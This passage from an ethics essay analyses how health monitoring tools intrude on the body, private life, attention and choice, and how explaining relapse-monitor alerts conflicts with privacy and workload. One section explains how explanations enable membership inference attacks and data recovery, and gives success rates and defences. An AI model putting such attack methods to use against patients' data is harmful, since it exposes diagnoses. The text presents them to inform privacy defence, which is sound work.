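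## Intrusiveness: four ways a health tool can intrude

The records an investigator uses to trace a wrong insulin dose also show when the patient ate, when he slept and which alarms he ignored. A tool can intrude heavily on a patient's privacy while barely affecting his body, attention or choices, so patients learn very little from a label such as "non-invasive".

A tool intrudes on the body when part of it is in or on the patient, or when it changes how the body works. It intrudes on private life when it gives other people information they would not otherwise have, including what they can infer from the data. A phone's location log holds only coordinates and times, but it can show that someone has stopped going to work or now spends the night at a new address. A tool intrudes on attention when alarms, tasks or worry keep making the patient think about it. It intrudes on choice when it decides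 something for the patient, makes an option harder to take or changes what the patient wants.

Klein (2023), in *What does it mean to call a medical device invasive?*, divides intrusions differently, into physical, mental and social ones. The mental group covers different problems. A device that reads brain signals might reveal a bank PIN. An implanted defibrillator, which corrects a dangerous heart rhythm with a shock, can leave its owner waiting for the next shock wherever they go. Brain stimulation can produce an urge to gamble. It makes sense to separate these as intrusions on private life, attention and choice because they need different remedies. Restricting access to data doesn't help a patient who is afraid of being shocked. Klein's social intrusions can fall under several of the four headings. A glucose monitor that speaks its readings aloud at dinner interrupts the meal and also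 reveals to everyone at the table what the patient has been eating.

### Invasiveness, risk and inconvenience

Doctors and ethicists most often define an invasive medical intervention as one that breaks the skin or inserts an object into the body. De Marco and colleagues (2023) argue in *What makes a medical intervention invasive?* that this definition does not match how people use the word. People describe some procedures as more invasive than others, although a procedure either breaks the skin or doesn't. Whether they call something invasive can depend on the alternatives, and they also apply the word to interventions that are not physical.

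De Marco and colleagues distinguish basic invasiveness from threshold invasiveness. According to the commentary *Rethinking medical invasiveness in the clinical encounter* (2024), basic invasiveness comes in degrees and has at least a physical and a mental type, while threshold invasiveness can depend on what the intervention is compared with. Keyhole surgery on a knee seems hardly invasive compared with opening the joint, but very invasive compared with physiotherapy. Intrusiveness also depends on the comparison. A glucose sensor under the skin may be a relief to someone who would otherwise prick a finger eight times a day, but an imposition on a healthy employee whose insurer wants the readings.

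Affleck, Cons and Kolstoe (2024), in *If we expand the criteria for what makes a medical intervention invasive*, reject the idea of mental invasiveness. Everything we see or hear enters the mind from outside, so if entry alone makes something invasive, every conversation is invasive. If only unwanted or distressing entries count, then "invasive" just means "harmful", which De Marco and colleagues say they did not intend.

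An effect on the mind can be significant without causing distress, which offers a way out of this dilemma. *An Intuitive, Abductive Argument for a Right against Mental Interference* describes a hypothetical case in which a neuroscientist secretly changes someone's beliefs with brain stimulation. The victim might feel well, but the neuroscientist has clearly wronged her. *The right to mental integrity in the age of neurotechnology* discusses the view that only significant interference with the mind or body infringes a right. Waving a hand near someone's arm may stir the hairs on it, but that is too slight to violate the person's bodily integrity. It is difficult to say when interference becomes significant, and a therapy chatbot that gently steers a user's mood every evening would be a hard case.

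Affleck and colleagues also make a practical point that holds even if their dilemma fails. They sit on a research ethics committee that often sees studies involving questions about suicidal thoughts. They tell researchers to warn participants that the questions may upset them and to list sources of support, and they doubt that calling the study "mentally invasive" would help anyone. Similarly, a patient deciding whether to accept a relapse monitor needs to know what it records and who will see the data, whether or not philosophers call it invasive.

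Physical invasiveness is therefore only one part of intrusiveness. A camera in a patient's bedroom doesn't break the skin, but most people would call it intrusive. Klein also distinguishes intrusiveness from danger. An antibiotic tablet can cause a fatal allergic reaction without revealing anything about the patient, while the bedroom camera poses almost no physical risk. Inconvenience, the time or effort something takes, is also different from intrusiveness. Waiting an hour for a scan is inconvenient, but an alarm that wakes the patient at three every morning intrudes on their attention, because they can't put it aside and do something else.

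### Four tools compared

The table shows how four tools intrude.

| Tool | Body | Private life | Attention | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finger-prick glucose test | A small wound each time | One number, which the patient sees first | The patient must stop and test | Very little |
| Passive phone sensing | None | Movement, sleep, phone use and what they imply | Almost none until an alert | Depends on what the clinic does after an alert |
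| Adaptive brain stimulation | Electrodes in the brain | Continuous brain signals | Usually little, apart from check-ups | May alter mood and impulses |
| Pill with a sensor | A swallowed sensor and a skin patch | Whether and when the patient took the drug | Looking after the patch and the app | Makes it hard to skip a dose unnoticed |

A finger-prick test is painful and has to be repeated several times a day. But it measures only one substance at one moment, and the patient can keep the result to himself.

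Phone sensing takes no effort from users and can reveal a lot about them. *Leveraging the Potential of Digital Technology for Better Individualized Treatment* (Fröhlich, Bontridder and colleagues, 2022) reviews research on detecting Parkinson's disease from everyday behaviour, including typing on keyboards and touchscreens, speaking on the telephone, walking, and how much facial expressions vary between selfies. A patient who shares typing data so that a clinic can detect depression may therefore also be sharing evidence of an undiagnosed brain disease.

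These methods are less powerful than that list suggests. Fröhlich and colleagues note that much of the research on voice involved people whose disease was already moderate or advanced, and that candidate markers still need proper clinical validation. Even an unreliable inference can intrude. If an insurer or employer acts on a false sign of Parkinson's disease, the patient loses some control over her life because of a mistake.

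Adaptive brain stimulation intrudes in almost every way. Surgeons place electrodes deep in the brain, and a pulse generator under the skin supplies the current. Conventional devices stimulate at settings a clinician has fixed, while adaptive, or closed-loop, devices also record brain activity and adjust the current in response. In one common design for Parkinson's disease, the current rises when a brain rhythm associated with slow movement grows stronger and falls when that rhythm weakens.

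Klein reports that deep brain stimulation for movement disorders can increase impulsivity, including the desire to gamble or have sex. A patient who does not recognise such a desire as her own may experience it as an intrusion. The device can also affect a patient's relationships. Klein describes a young woman in a trial of stimulation for depression who often argued with her father. During one argument, he suggested that her settings needed turning up, but she thought the quarrel had nothing to do with the device. Such disputes could be harder to settle with an adaptive system, because the stimulation may have changed several times that day without anyone deciding to change it.

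The benefits may still justify these intrusions. In a small blinded trial by Carina Oehrn and colleagues, published in 2024, four people with Parkinson's disease spent about half as much time with their most bothersome symptom under adaptive stimulation as under conventional stimulation. FDA approved a commercial adaptive system for Parkinson's disease in February 2025. Adaptive stimulation may even intrude less than conventional stimulation if it causes fewer side effects. But researchers can learn little about whether patients mind a device reading their brain activity by measuring relief from stiffness or tremor, so they would have to ask patients separately.

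The pill with a sensor raises the question of whether swallowing a pill can be invasive. The FDA approved the first such drug, a version of the antipsychotic aripiprazole, in 2017. The sensor sends a signal when it reaches the stomach, a patch on the skin detects the signal, and an app passes the record to the clinician if the patient agrees. Affleck and colleagues think it helpful to describe swallowing a telemetry pill as invasive, and accept that by the same logic swallowing any medicine would be invasive too. The definition in *What is an invasive procedure?*, which was developed from 3,946 clinical papers, excludes medicines unless they are given during an invasive procedure.

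Neither approach identifies what patients are likely to object to, which is that someone else can now find out whether they took the drug. The added bodily intrusion is only a tiny sensor and a patch, since the ordinary version of the drug enters the body in the same way. Many people quietly skip doses of an antipsychotic because of its side effects, and a patient who does so with the sensor version must either explain herself or stop sharing the data. If her discharge from hospital depends on the record, she has little choice about taking the drug. The record can also be wrong, for instance because the patch has come loose, and she may have to prove that she took a pill she did take.

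No general formula can add these intrusions together. *Justifications for Non-Consensual Medical Intervention* points out that many countries allow quarantine without consent but often prohibit medical treatment without it. That suggests lawmakers consider an intrusion on the body worse than one on movement. But the article questions whether this ranking is obviously right, since people need freedom of movement to keep up their relationships. A designer can still call one tool less intrusive than another if it intrudes no more in any of the four ways and less in at least one. In other cases, such as replacing finger-pricks with a sensor that uploads every reading, which tool is less intrusive depends on what the patient minds more.

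### Tools that patients forget

Designers often try to make monitoring unobtrusive, so that patients hardly notice it. Such monitoring intrudes less on patients' attention, but it may intrude more on their private life and choice.

Muller, van Delden and van Thiel (2025), in *Towards responsible surveillance in preventive health data-AI research*, argue that unobtrusive monitoring can make people less aware of where data collection begins and ends. They adopt a definition of surveillance as focused, systematic and routine attention to personal details in order to influence, manage, protect or direct people. A relapse monitor fits this definition even if everyone involved means well. Muller and colleagues argue that patients become passive sources of data, with little control over how it is used and few opportunities to challenge that use. Their argument is conceptual, and they did not measure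 how quickly patients forget that a device is recording.

The effort of a finger-prick also gives the patient a chance to refuse. Someone who tests four times a day can refuse 1,460 times a year, whereas a patient who consents to phone sensing may decide only once, in a clinic, with a doctor waiting. Six months later the phone will still be recording, even if she has begun an affair, joined a political group or changed her mind about being recorded. If she has forgotten about the recording, she can't object to it, and the clinic may take her silence for agreement.

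Forgetting about a health device is sometimes harmless. Klein notes that people often stop noticing devices that work well, so a person with an insulin pump can enjoy a meal without thinking about it. Whether this is a problem depends on who learns or decides something while the patient isn't thinking about the device. A patient can safely forget a pump that doesn't share its readings, at least until it needs attention, but has good reason to be reminded of one that sends every reading to an employer.

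A tool can intrude on a patient without her noticing. We would say that a neighbour who watched someone through a hole in the wall had intruded on her, even if she never found out. Her not knowing would make it worse, because she would have no chance to cover the hole. A relapse monitor differs because the patient once agreed to it, but that agreement justifies less as time passes and the data reveal things she did not expect when she gave it. A monthly message that lists what the phone has recorded and offers to stop recording would restore some of her control, though it would also intrude slightly on her attention.

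### The least restrictive effective means

*Qualitative and quantitative interpretations of the least restrictive means* (Byskov, 2019) explains the principle in public health ethics that officials should restrict freedom no more than is necessary to achieve a health goal. For example, they should not make a vaccine compulsory if a voluntary programme would control the disease equally well. The benefit must also be proportionate to the interference. Isolating someone for days with a common cold would be disproportionate even if isolation were the only way to stop the cold spreading.

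The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body, turned this idea into a ladder of interventions in *Public health* (2007). Measures on higher rungs need stronger justification. The rungs below follow Byskov's version of the ladder, and the examples apply them to an imaginary clinic with a relapse monitor.

| Rung, from most to least restrictive | What the clinic might do |
|---|---|
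| 1. Eliminate choice | Obtain an order that forces the patient to accept monitoring |
| 2. Restrict choice | Offer early discharge only to patients who accept it |
| 3. Guide choice through disincentives | Charge a fee to patients who refuse |
| 4. Guide choice through incentives | Pay the phone bill of patients who accept |
| 5. Change the default | Monitor everyone who doesn't opt out |
| 6. Enable choice | Offer monitoring to anyone who wants it |
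| 7. Provide information | Teach patients the early signs of relapse |
| 8. Do nothing or simply monitor the situation | Continue with ordinary appointments |

A clinic cannot simply borrow the ladder, because it ranks pressure on choice and was not meant to rank intrusions on private life. The bottom rung, "simply monitor", shows the problem. A health agency that monitors an outbreak by counting cases restricts nobody's choices, but a clinic that monitors one patient may be following her location all day. On rungs 1 to 6 the software collects the same data from each patient it monitors, though a patient on rung 6 has asked for it and a patient on rung 1 has not. Byskov quotes an earlier framework by James Childress and colleagues, who recommend the least restrictive alternative when a policy infringes autonomy and the least intrusive one when it infringes privacy. A clinic should therefore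 ask how much data it needs as well as how hard it may press patients to provide it.

The answer depends heavily on how the clinic defines its aim. Suppose again that it has 10,000 patients, of whom 100 will relapse in the coming month. A weekly text message asking patients how they feel would catch 50 of these relapses early, tracking movement and sleep would catch 65, and adding location and call records would catch 70. If the aim is to catch at least 60, movement and sleep data are enough, and the principle rules out collecting location and call records. If the aim is to catch 70, the principle permits collecting those as well. A developer can therefore justify collecting almost any amount of data by setting the aim high enough.

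With location and call records, the clinic would catch five more relapses a month, but it would have to track the movements and calls of 2,000 people for each one. That might be worthwhile if contacting patients early often saves a life, but not if it usually brings an appointment forward by three days.

### Objections to the ladder

Angus Dawson argues in *Snakes and ladders* (2016) that the ladder is not a useful model and is likely to lead to poor decisions. Byskov, who discusses this and other criticisms, thinks the ladder goes wrong if it only counts how many options people have left. Officials also care about values such as equality and effectiveness. During an epidemic, doing nothing needs a stronger justification than a moderate restriction. The Nuffield Council itself says that doing nothing requires justification, so this objection is stronger against the picture of a ladder than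 against the reasoning behind it.

Byskov adds that some freedoms matter more than others. The freedom to look after one's children is more valuable than the freedom to choose between two equally good brands of washing liquid. The same restriction can also affect people differently, since isolation is harder on a disabled person who depends on relatives for care. He therefore proposes asking whether a measure interferes with freedoms that are valuable to the people concerned. This suits health tools because location tracking, for example, may hardly matter to one patient, while another, who has escaped a violent partner, may be terrified that someone could obtain the data. But someone has to decide which freedoms are valuable, and a clinic that decides for its patients may underrate the ones it finds inconvenient.

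An intervention can also increase freedom. *A balanced intervention ladder* (2015) objects that the Nuffield ladder assumes people are most autonomous when nobody intervenes, and proposes a two-sided ladder on which interventions can increase or reduce autonomy. A vaccine subsidy, one of Byskov's examples, gives poorer people a choice they did not have before.

In psychiatry this leads to a serious argument for monitoring. If nobody notices that a patient is becoming ill, the next intervention may be police at the door and weeks on a locked ward. Leaving her alone now could therefore lead to far more intrusion later. Let M be the burden of a year's monitoring and D the burden of one forced admission, both judged by the patient. Let p₀ be her yearly chance of a forced admission without monitoring and p₁ her chance with it. Monitoring reduces the total burden of intrusion if

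M < (p₀ − p₁) × D

Suppose that monitoring lowers her yearly chance of a forced admission from 10% to 7%. Monitoring is then less intrusive overall only if a year of it is less than 3% as bad as a forced admission, so she would have to prefer 33 years of monitoring to being detained once. For someone who has often been detained, the chance might fall from 50% to 35%, which lowers the figure to about seven years. The argument is much stronger for patients at high risk of coercion than for patients with the same diagnosis in general.

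The formula leaves out the other benefits of early treatment, which may justify monitoring on their own. It also assumes that monitoring reduces forced admissions. Most flags from a relapse monitor are likely to be false, and if staff respond to them with force, p₁ could be higher than p₀. Anyone who defends a monitor as an alternative to coercion should therefore have to show that monitored patients are detained less often.

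### What patients, caregivers and clinicians accept

Rai, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Stakeholder Criteria for Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Based Computer Perception Tools*, interviewed 20 adolescents aged 12 to 17, 20 caregivers, 20 clinicians and 20 developers about software that infers a person's mental state or behaviour from phones, wearables and similar sensors. Participants said they would trust such tools if the results agreed with what they already knew or believed, if developers had tested the tools rigorously, if the tools were explainable and could cope with complicated conditions, and if they supported clinicians' judgement without replacing it.

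Agreement with existing knowledge came up especially often. Seven of the 20 adolescents wanted results to fit their own beliefs and experiences, and eight of the 20 caregivers wanted them to match other sources they trusted. Rai and colleagues warn that this invites confirmation bias. It could also defeat the purpose of a relapse monitor, which is most useful when it detects something the patient and family have missed. By this criterion, they should distrust such a result because it contradicts what they believe.

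The interviews are better evidence about trust than about intrusion. A teenager may dislike a monitor because they trust it to be accurate. The families came from a related study testing similar tools, so people who strongly object to sensing had probably already opted out. Nine of the 20 adolescents had no clinical diagnosis, and the others had conditions such as autism, anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorder. Adults with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder, for whom a false alarm could lead to detention, might answer very differently.

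*Stakeholder Perspectives on Humanistic Implementation of Computer Perception in Healthcare* (Kostick-Quenet, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) reports on the same project, with 21 scholars of ethics, law, policy and philosophy added. Privacy and harm to patients were among the seven main areas of concern. The researchers propose that patients and clinicians draw up a "personalized roadmap" before monitoring starts. It would set out what the tool measures, when the patient hears about the results, what level of risk triggers action and what happens if the patient disagrees with the software. Patients could then consent to the consequences of an alert as well as to the sensor. The roadmap remains a proposal, and it would need regular review because a patient's wishes may change after agreeing to it.

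People sometimes want a tool to know more about them. Jeon, Bunyi and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Designing AI For Mental Health Support With Young Adults of Color (YOC)*, held a two-day workshop with 13 Asian, Black and Hispanic or Latino adults aged 18 to 24. Participants found generic chatbot advice unhelpful and wanted chatbots to begin by asking about things like ethnicity and family life. Answering a question is less intrusive than being watched, because the user can decline or lie. But the participants rarely discussed privacy, so their enthusiasm is weak evidence that they would accept the consequences of disclosure, such as other people reading their answers. They were also not a sample of patients.

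Patients and clinicians can disagree about whether a procedure is invasive, even when both know it well. Klein describes interviews with 17 people involved in an early trial of focused ultrasound, which destroys a small area of brain tissue without opening the skull. All the clinicians called it invasive, but only half of the patients did. One clinician pointed to the irreversible damage to the brain, while a patient said that it was "not real surgery". In another study that Klein cites, 48 people with experience of electrical or magnetic treatments for depression, including 16 patients, distinguished physical, emotional and lifestyle invasiveness. Clinicians who assess only the physical kind may therefore misjudge how much a treatment burdens the patient.

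Sensors are a harder problem in hospital wards, because patients often can't walk away from them. Some British psychiatric wards have installed bedroom cameras that can measure patients' pulse and breathing at night, so staff don't have to wake them to check. The cameras intrude less on sleep and attention but more on private life. Some patients may welcome this, while others object strongly to a camera in the room where they undress. In 2024 Griffiths and colleagues reviewed research on surveillance technology in mental health wards and found too little good evidence that it improved safety. Without such evidence, staff can't claim that the camera is the least intrusive effective means, and they should at least let patients choose in-person checks instead.

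## Why the three requirements conflict

A clinic that chooses the least intrusive relapse monitor it can find still has to explain the alerts and answer for them, and both usually involve looking more closely at patients. Suppose software on each patient's phone tracks movement, sleep, calls and messages, but each alert gives only the patient's name and the words "high risk of relapse", and nobody at the clinic sees the data behind it. The nurse who receives the alert doesn't know what to ask the patient, and if the alert is wrong, neither of them can find out why. The clinic can fix these problems one at a time, but each fix has a drawback.

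### Adding a reason

The clinic first asks the developer to add a reason, and the next alert reads "high risk: fewer calls to friends". The nurse now has something to ask about, but she has also learned about the patient's social life without the patient telling her, and she would have learned it even if the alert were a false alarm. The software also became more intrusive, because it had to work out which phone numbers belong to friends to give that reason.

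*Using Passive Sensing to Predict Psychosis Relapse* (Eisner, Ball and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 58 people with psychosis about a planned monitor of this kind. Privacy concerns were discussed by 43 of them, although 25 had few worries about the method themselves. Some feared that call, text and location data could reveal an affair, an abusive relationship or their sex life to clinicians. They had only heard the monitor described, so they might mind it more or less after using it for a month.

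Whether giving the reason for an alert reduces a patient's privacy depends on who receives it. A patient who learns from an alert that the software counts her calls loses no privacy by learning it, because the software was already counting them. Hiding this would only make it harder for her to object. If the reason shocks her, the clinic did not explain the monitor properly when it asked for her consent. But when the reason goes to a nurse, another person learns something private about the patient. No wording can avoid this, because a reason that revealed nothing about the patient would be useless to the nurse.

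Patients who know what triggers an alert may also change their behaviour. One participant imagined people getting up earlier, walking more and meeting more people to impress their psychiatrist, and another expected to feel obliged to go out on some days. Such changes take away some freedom from patients who are well and may hide a relapse in those who are falling ill. A vaguer explanation, such as "change in social contact" instead of "fewer calls to friends", would be harder to game but also harder to check.

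Explanations also take attention to read. In *Accountable AI for Healthcare IoT Systems*, Bagave, Westberg and colleagues (2022) cite the principles that a good explanation should be sound, be complete, and not overwhelm the reader. A complete account of a month of phone data would overwhelm almost anyone. The usual remedy is to layer the explanation so that each reader sees only as much as they need.

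| Reader | What they see | When |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | "Your sleep and phone use have changed. Would you like a call?" | With the alert |
| Nurse | "Fewer calls to friends, later nights" | With the alert |
| Investigator | Inputs, score, threshold and model version | After a complaint or serious incident |

Layered explanations take less attention to read and limit how many people see the details, but they don't reduce how much data the phone collects. They can also leave the patient with the vaguest account of her own life, so she should be able to open every layer about herself.

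### Explanations that leak the training data

Explanations can also expose people whom the clinic has never met. The developer built the relapse model from earlier patients' records, and in a membership inference attack, someone tries to find out whether a particular person's records were included. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that membership in the training data of a disease detection model suggests that the person has the disease. A relapse model built entirely from people with psychosis could therefore reveal a diagnosis. For a sepsis model built from all of a hospital's inpatients, membership would show little more than that someone had once stayed there.

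In *XposedMIA*, Hamdache, Oksuz and colleagues (2026) carried out such an attack using only a model's answer and its explanation. Models often respond slightly differently to records they were trained on than to new ones, including in how much a record must change before the answer changes. An outsider would normally need to submit many altered copies of a record to estimate that distance, but a counterfactual explanation gives an estimate immediately. If the alert comes with the explanation "there would have been no alert with 12 calls instead of 8", the distance is about four calls. LIME, which approximates the model around one patient, allows a similar calculation.

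The attacker first needs about 30 to 100 people whose membership is known, to learn whether members tend to lie nearer or farther away and to choose a cutoff distance. After that, one query per person is enough. The attack's highest success rate across four tabular and two image datasets was 0.95.

This does not mean that any given patient has a 95% chance of exposure. Hamdache and colleagues used standard benchmark data, and an attacker must already have a person's record to test whether it was in the training data. A monitor that reports only to a care team is also harder to query than an internet service. As with sepsis alerts, many positive results are false when few of the people tested are true cases. Suppose an attacker tests 10,000 people, of whom 100 were in the training data and 9,900 were not, and is right 95% of the time for both groups. The attacker would correctly identify 95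 of the 100 but wrongly identify 495 others, so only 16% of the people identified would have been in the training data.

*SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviewed 25 studies of attacks that use explanations and found no type of explanation that was always unsafe. The preprint *Explanations Leak* (2026) reports a test on recordings of brain activity in which adding counterfactuals raised an attack's accuracy from 58% to 77%. But some attacks on diabetes data did hardly better than chance.

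Changing the explanation method does not by itself solve the problem. Hamdache and colleagues left out SHAP because it does not reveal the distance they need, but Oksuz and colleagues describe other attacks that use Shapley values to recover a patient's own data. If the model is a weighted sum and the values are exact, the recovery can be exact. Suppose the relapse model adds half a point of risk for each call below an average of 20 a week. A report that attributes 6 points to calls shows that the patient made 8 a week. An insurer who obtained the report and knew the weights could work this out without seeing the call log. Readable models make the calculation easier because their weights can be inspected, so a clinic that uses one should guard its explanations as carefully as the medical record.

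Some of this leakage is unavoidable, because the attack works best when the explanation is accurate. Hamdache and colleagues note that poor explanations make the attack less successful. Even Cinà and colleagues, who defend explainable AI in health care, accept that explanations can reveal who was in the training data.

Developers can still reduce the leakage. Differential privacy adds random noise, usually during training, so that no single person's record changes the model much. *Explanations Leak* warns that this may make the explanations less useful. *DeepLeak* (2026) suggests that the loss can be small. Oksuz and colleagues report that its protections cut leakage by 46.5% to 95%, while usefulness fell by at most 3.3% on average. Those tests used images, so the results might not be as good for a relapse monitor.

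### Collecting less

The clinic might instead respond to privacy worries by no longer recording whom patients call and by replacing their exact location with their distance from home. The reason in the alert then becomes "less activity outside the home", which could mean a relapse, a sprained ankle or a week of rain. With so little detail, the nurse can't easily judge how to respond, and the patient can't easily dispute the alert.

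Patients disagree about whether location data should be made less precise to reduce intrusion. In the 2025 interviews by Eisner and colleagues, half of those who commented on precision preferred less precise data because it felt less intrusive. The other half preferred exact location, mainly because it could help in an emergency. One participant doubted that blurring would hide much, since someone could still work out roughly where a person was going.

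A clinic can collect less data and still give specific reasons. A monitor that records only sleep can still report that a patient slept four hours on three of the last five nights. Dropping whole types of data may be better than making every type less detailed. The clinic can also ask the patient for missing context. One participant suggested that a phone that detects someone staying at home could ask whether they are enjoying it. The question interrupts the patient but lets them choose what to reveal. The conflict remains only when the discarded detail was needed to distinguish a relapse from ordinary life and the patient cannot or will not supply it.

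A more ambitious remedy is to process the data on the patient's phone and send the clinic only the alert and a short reason, so staff never hold the underlying record. Eisner and colleagues think that patients may accept a system that collects data without sharing every type with clinicians, because most objected to other people seeing it. But the software still monitors patients and sends its conclusions to the clinic.

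Keeping the evidence on the patient's phone also makes accountability harder, because if she loses the phone, the record of what triggered the alert may be lost too. Bagave and colleagues add that accounting for decisions after deployment puts extra demands on small devices, which have limited processing power and bandwidth. The phone could keep an encrypted log that only the patient can unlock, so that she could use it in a dispute. An independent body would need a spare key in case she died.

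Developers can apply the same idea to training. Muller and colleagues describe a European project on high blood pressure that uses federated analysis, which leaves the data where they are and shares only results. This protects the records themselves, but it doesn't protect against a membership attack, which works on the finished model. It may even help an attacker who takes part in the training because, as Hamdache and colleagues point out, such a participant would already have records known to be in the training data, which are needed to calibrate the attack.

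### Opening 1,070 records

To make someone answerable for the alerts, the clinic now requires a clinician to review the data behind each one before anybody acts. In *Views of People With Psychosis About Algorithm-Based Relapse Prediction and Data Sharing*, Eisner, Ball and colleagues (2026) report from the same 58 interviews that participants frequently asked for a person to oversee the algorithm. One said that someone would have to answer for the program's mistakes.

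In the earlier example, the monitor flagged 1,070 of the clinic's 10,000 patients in a month. At five minutes each, reviewing them takes 89 staff hours, more than half of a full-time post. Staff spend 82.5 of those hours reading through the calls, sleep and movements of 990 people who were not about to relapse. In total, they spend 67 minutes on reviews for every patient correctly flagged. In *Mental Health Professionals’ Perspectives on Digital Remote Monitoring in Services for People with Psychosis*, mental health staff worried about the workload and responsibility that monitoring would bring.

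The choice of reviewer also affects privacy. Some participants wanted alerts to go to people who knew them. Others preferred a dedicated team that understood the data, which would mean strangers reading it. One participant wanted outside bodies to oversee the system if a private company ran it, which would add more readers.

The clinic can reduce the intrusion by phoning patients before opening their records. Most participants thought a clinician should contact them directly after an alert. If the calls are as accurate as the earlier example assumed, they leave only 163 patients in doubt, and the clinician opens only those patients' records. The calls also take time, so this protects privacy more than it saves work.

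Sampled audits reduce both the reading and the intrusion, but they serve a different purpose. The table compares the options.

| What staff review | Records opened | Of people not about to relapse | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every flag | 1,070 | 990 | 89 hours |
| Flags still in doubt after a call | 163 | 99 | 14 hours |
| A random tenth of flags | 107 | About 99 | 9 hours |
| Relapses the tool missed | 20 | 0 | Under 2 hours |

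Auditing a random tenth of the month's flags will usually reveal a common fault. If a software error caused 21 of the flags, the sample would have about an 11% chance of missing them all. If the error caused only five, the chance would be 59%. The audit also doesn't help a patient outside the sample whose false alert leads to an unwanted visit.

Audits of flags also cannot reveal the 20 relapses that the tool missed. Staff would have to open about 450 unflagged records at random to find one. But most patients whose relapses were missed will come to the clinic's attention once they become ill. Staff can then review their data, ideally with their permission, without opening anyone else's.

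Record-keeping also creates conflict. One participant would agree to monitoring only if the clinic did not keep inaccurate information long-term. The concern is reasonable in psychiatry, where an old note about a suspected relapse can influence the next doctor. But a patient harmed by a false alert may need that record to prove the harm. The clinic could keep wrong alerts out of the health record, mark them as wrong in a separate sealed log, and delete them once the deadline for legal claims has passed.

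Some intrusion is unavoidable, because nobody can justify a decision about a patient without looking at the information behind it, but reading all 1,070 records is a design choice.

### An explanation as the developer's defence

Because the alerts now come with reasons and a clinician reviews them, the developer has a new defence. If a patient is harmed, the developer can argue that it told the clinician why the software raised the alert, so she could have checked. Clinicians already risk becoming liability sinks, meaning that they are held liable for harm the software helped cause. A licence that leaves every final decision to them looks fairer when the software explains its alerts.

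But the clinician may not have had the time or the means to check. The clinic receives about 36 flags a day. Reading them at five minutes each would take three hours, and a nurse who has one hour can spend only 100 seconds on each. She also cannot tell from her screen whether "fewer calls to friends" is a sign of illness. She would have to reach the patient, who may not answer.

*Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* (Omeljančiuk, Peičius et al., 2026) cites research on false confirmation, in which the AI agrees with a clinician's mistake and the clinician accepts the agreement uncritically. This happened in an estimated 5% to 30% of decisions, depending on how accurate the clinician and the system were, and explanations did not meaningfully reduce it. A developer that presents explanations as the safeguard against such errors is therefore relying on weak protection.

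Fear of lawsuits can also make explanations worse. If an alert is based on 40 factors, the developer has a legal reason to list them all, so that nobody can accuse it of hiding one. But the nurse who reads the alert needs only the two or three that matter most.

This conflict comes mainly from poor design and one-sided contracts. A true, readable reason for an alert usually makes it easier to tell who made a mistake. It becomes a problem when the developer also uses it as a legal notice that transfers the risk. The clinic and developer could agree in advance how many alerts a nurse can properly check in the time she has. If she can check 12 and 36 arrive, neither of them should be able to claim that she reviewed the other 24. They would have to raise the alert threshold, pay for more staff or take responsibility for the unchecked alerts themselves.

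### When the tool acts first

Finally, the clinic lets the monitor act without a nurse. When the risk is high, the patient's phone displays the message, "You may be relapsing. Please contact your team." The monitor now intervenes directly, and the patient has a stronger claim to an explanation because no clinician has considered her case. But the explanation can't spare her the intrusion, because she will already have read the warning by the time she reads it.

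Some participants in the 2026 paper by Eisner and colleagues feared that a false warning could be stressful enough to cause a real relapse, and one called it a self-fulfilling prophecy. Some wanted to hear such news from a person instead. Others would welcome the warning as a prompt to take care of themselves, even if it was wrong. In the example, 990 people would receive a false warning in one month.

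A closed-loop insulin system leaves even less time to consider its reasons. If it adjusts the dose every five minutes, it makes 288 decisions a day. A patient who spent ten seconds reading the reason for each would need 48 minutes a day, and many of the doses would arrive while she was asleep. The demand for reasons is strongest when a tool intervenes directly, but the fastest of these tools act before anyone can use the reasons.

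Whether the tool should wait for a reader depends on what the delay costs. Let r be the share of outputs that are wrong and that the reader would stop, H the harm that each of those would do, and D the average cost of delaying an output. Waiting is worthwhile if

r × H > D

Suppose a nurse phones before the warning goes out and correctly rules out relapse in 90% of the false cases. She then stops 891 of the 1,070 messages, so r is 83%, and waiting is worthwhile unless the delay does nearly as much harm as a false warning. D must also include the harm to the 16 relapsing patients she wrongly reassures. For the pump, suppose one dose in 1,000 is wrong and the patient would catch half of these errors. Then r is 0.05%, and waiting is worthwhile only if a wrong dose does more than 2,000 times as much harm as an average delay. That is unlikely when some delays would last all night and leave the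 patient without the insulin she needs.

The timing problem is unavoidable for the pump, because waiting would defeat the treatment. For the relapse message, it comes from a decision to leave out the nurse. A therapy chatbot is in between. The company running it could hold back a reply about suicide until a counsellor had read it, but a person in crisis might not wait.

### Explaining earlier or later

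When a tool cannot wait, some of the explanation can come earlier. Before a patient starts using a pump, her clinic can tell her when it will stop delivering insulin and the largest dose it can give. She can consent to those rules without reading about each dose. Knowing the rules does not help her catch an unexpected error, so the pump still needs built-in limits and alarms.

Before a client discloses anything sensitive, psychotherapists explain what kind of help is available, how the sessions will work, the limits of confidentiality and what to do if the client feels unsupported. Pendse and colleagues call this role induction. Chatbot users rarely get such an introduction. Many start with everyday tasks such as programming and turn to the same chatbot later, when they are in distress. Pendse and colleagues want chatbots to provide role induction and to let people set out their wishes in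 advance. But a long introduction could drive away someone who needs help, since extra barriers to care can make people drop out.

Other explanations can come after the event. Participants in the 2026 paper overwhelmingly wanted the clinic to tell them about errors promptly and openly, and some expected an apology and an account of what would change. A pump could produce a report after every dangerous fall in glucose, showing the readings it used and the doses it gave. The report should appear automatically or whenever the patient asks for one, because a company that could choose which events to explain might leave out the embarrassing ones.

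Explaining a decision afterwards requires a detailed log, which brings back some of the intrusion that on-device processing was meant to reduce. To limit this, a pump can store the log itself and release only the hours around an incident. A later explanation is more useful when the harm is reversible. An explanation the next morning comes soon enough to correct a pump's settings before the following night, but by then a chatbot's reply may already have persuaded someone to stop taking her medication.

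## How designers and regulators set priorities

Designers who cannot fully meet all three requirements must choose which to prioritize. Many begin by asking the people who will use the tool or be affected by it, but the answers depend on whom they ask and how they word the question.

### What developers and clinicians want

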